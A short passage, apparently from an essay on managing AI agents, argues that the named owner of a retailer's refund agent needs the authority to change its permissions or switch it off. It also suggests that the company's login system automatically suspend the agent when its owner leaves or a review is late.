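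A named owner can also become a scapegoat. Epstein and colleagues describe how people blame whoever is closest to a failure, as when a passenger shouts at an airline's desk clerk about a cancelled flight. If the head of customer service owns the refund agent but can't change its permissions or switch it off, listing her in the register only gives the company someone to blame. She needs the authority to do both, and enough time to review the agent's work.

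The retailer can also enforce a review date more strictly for an asset than for an employee. Its login system could suspend the agent automatically if the owner leaves or a review is a week late. Suspending Dana because her manager had forgotten her appraisal would be unfair, while suspending the agent would create a backlog of refunds until somebody did the review.
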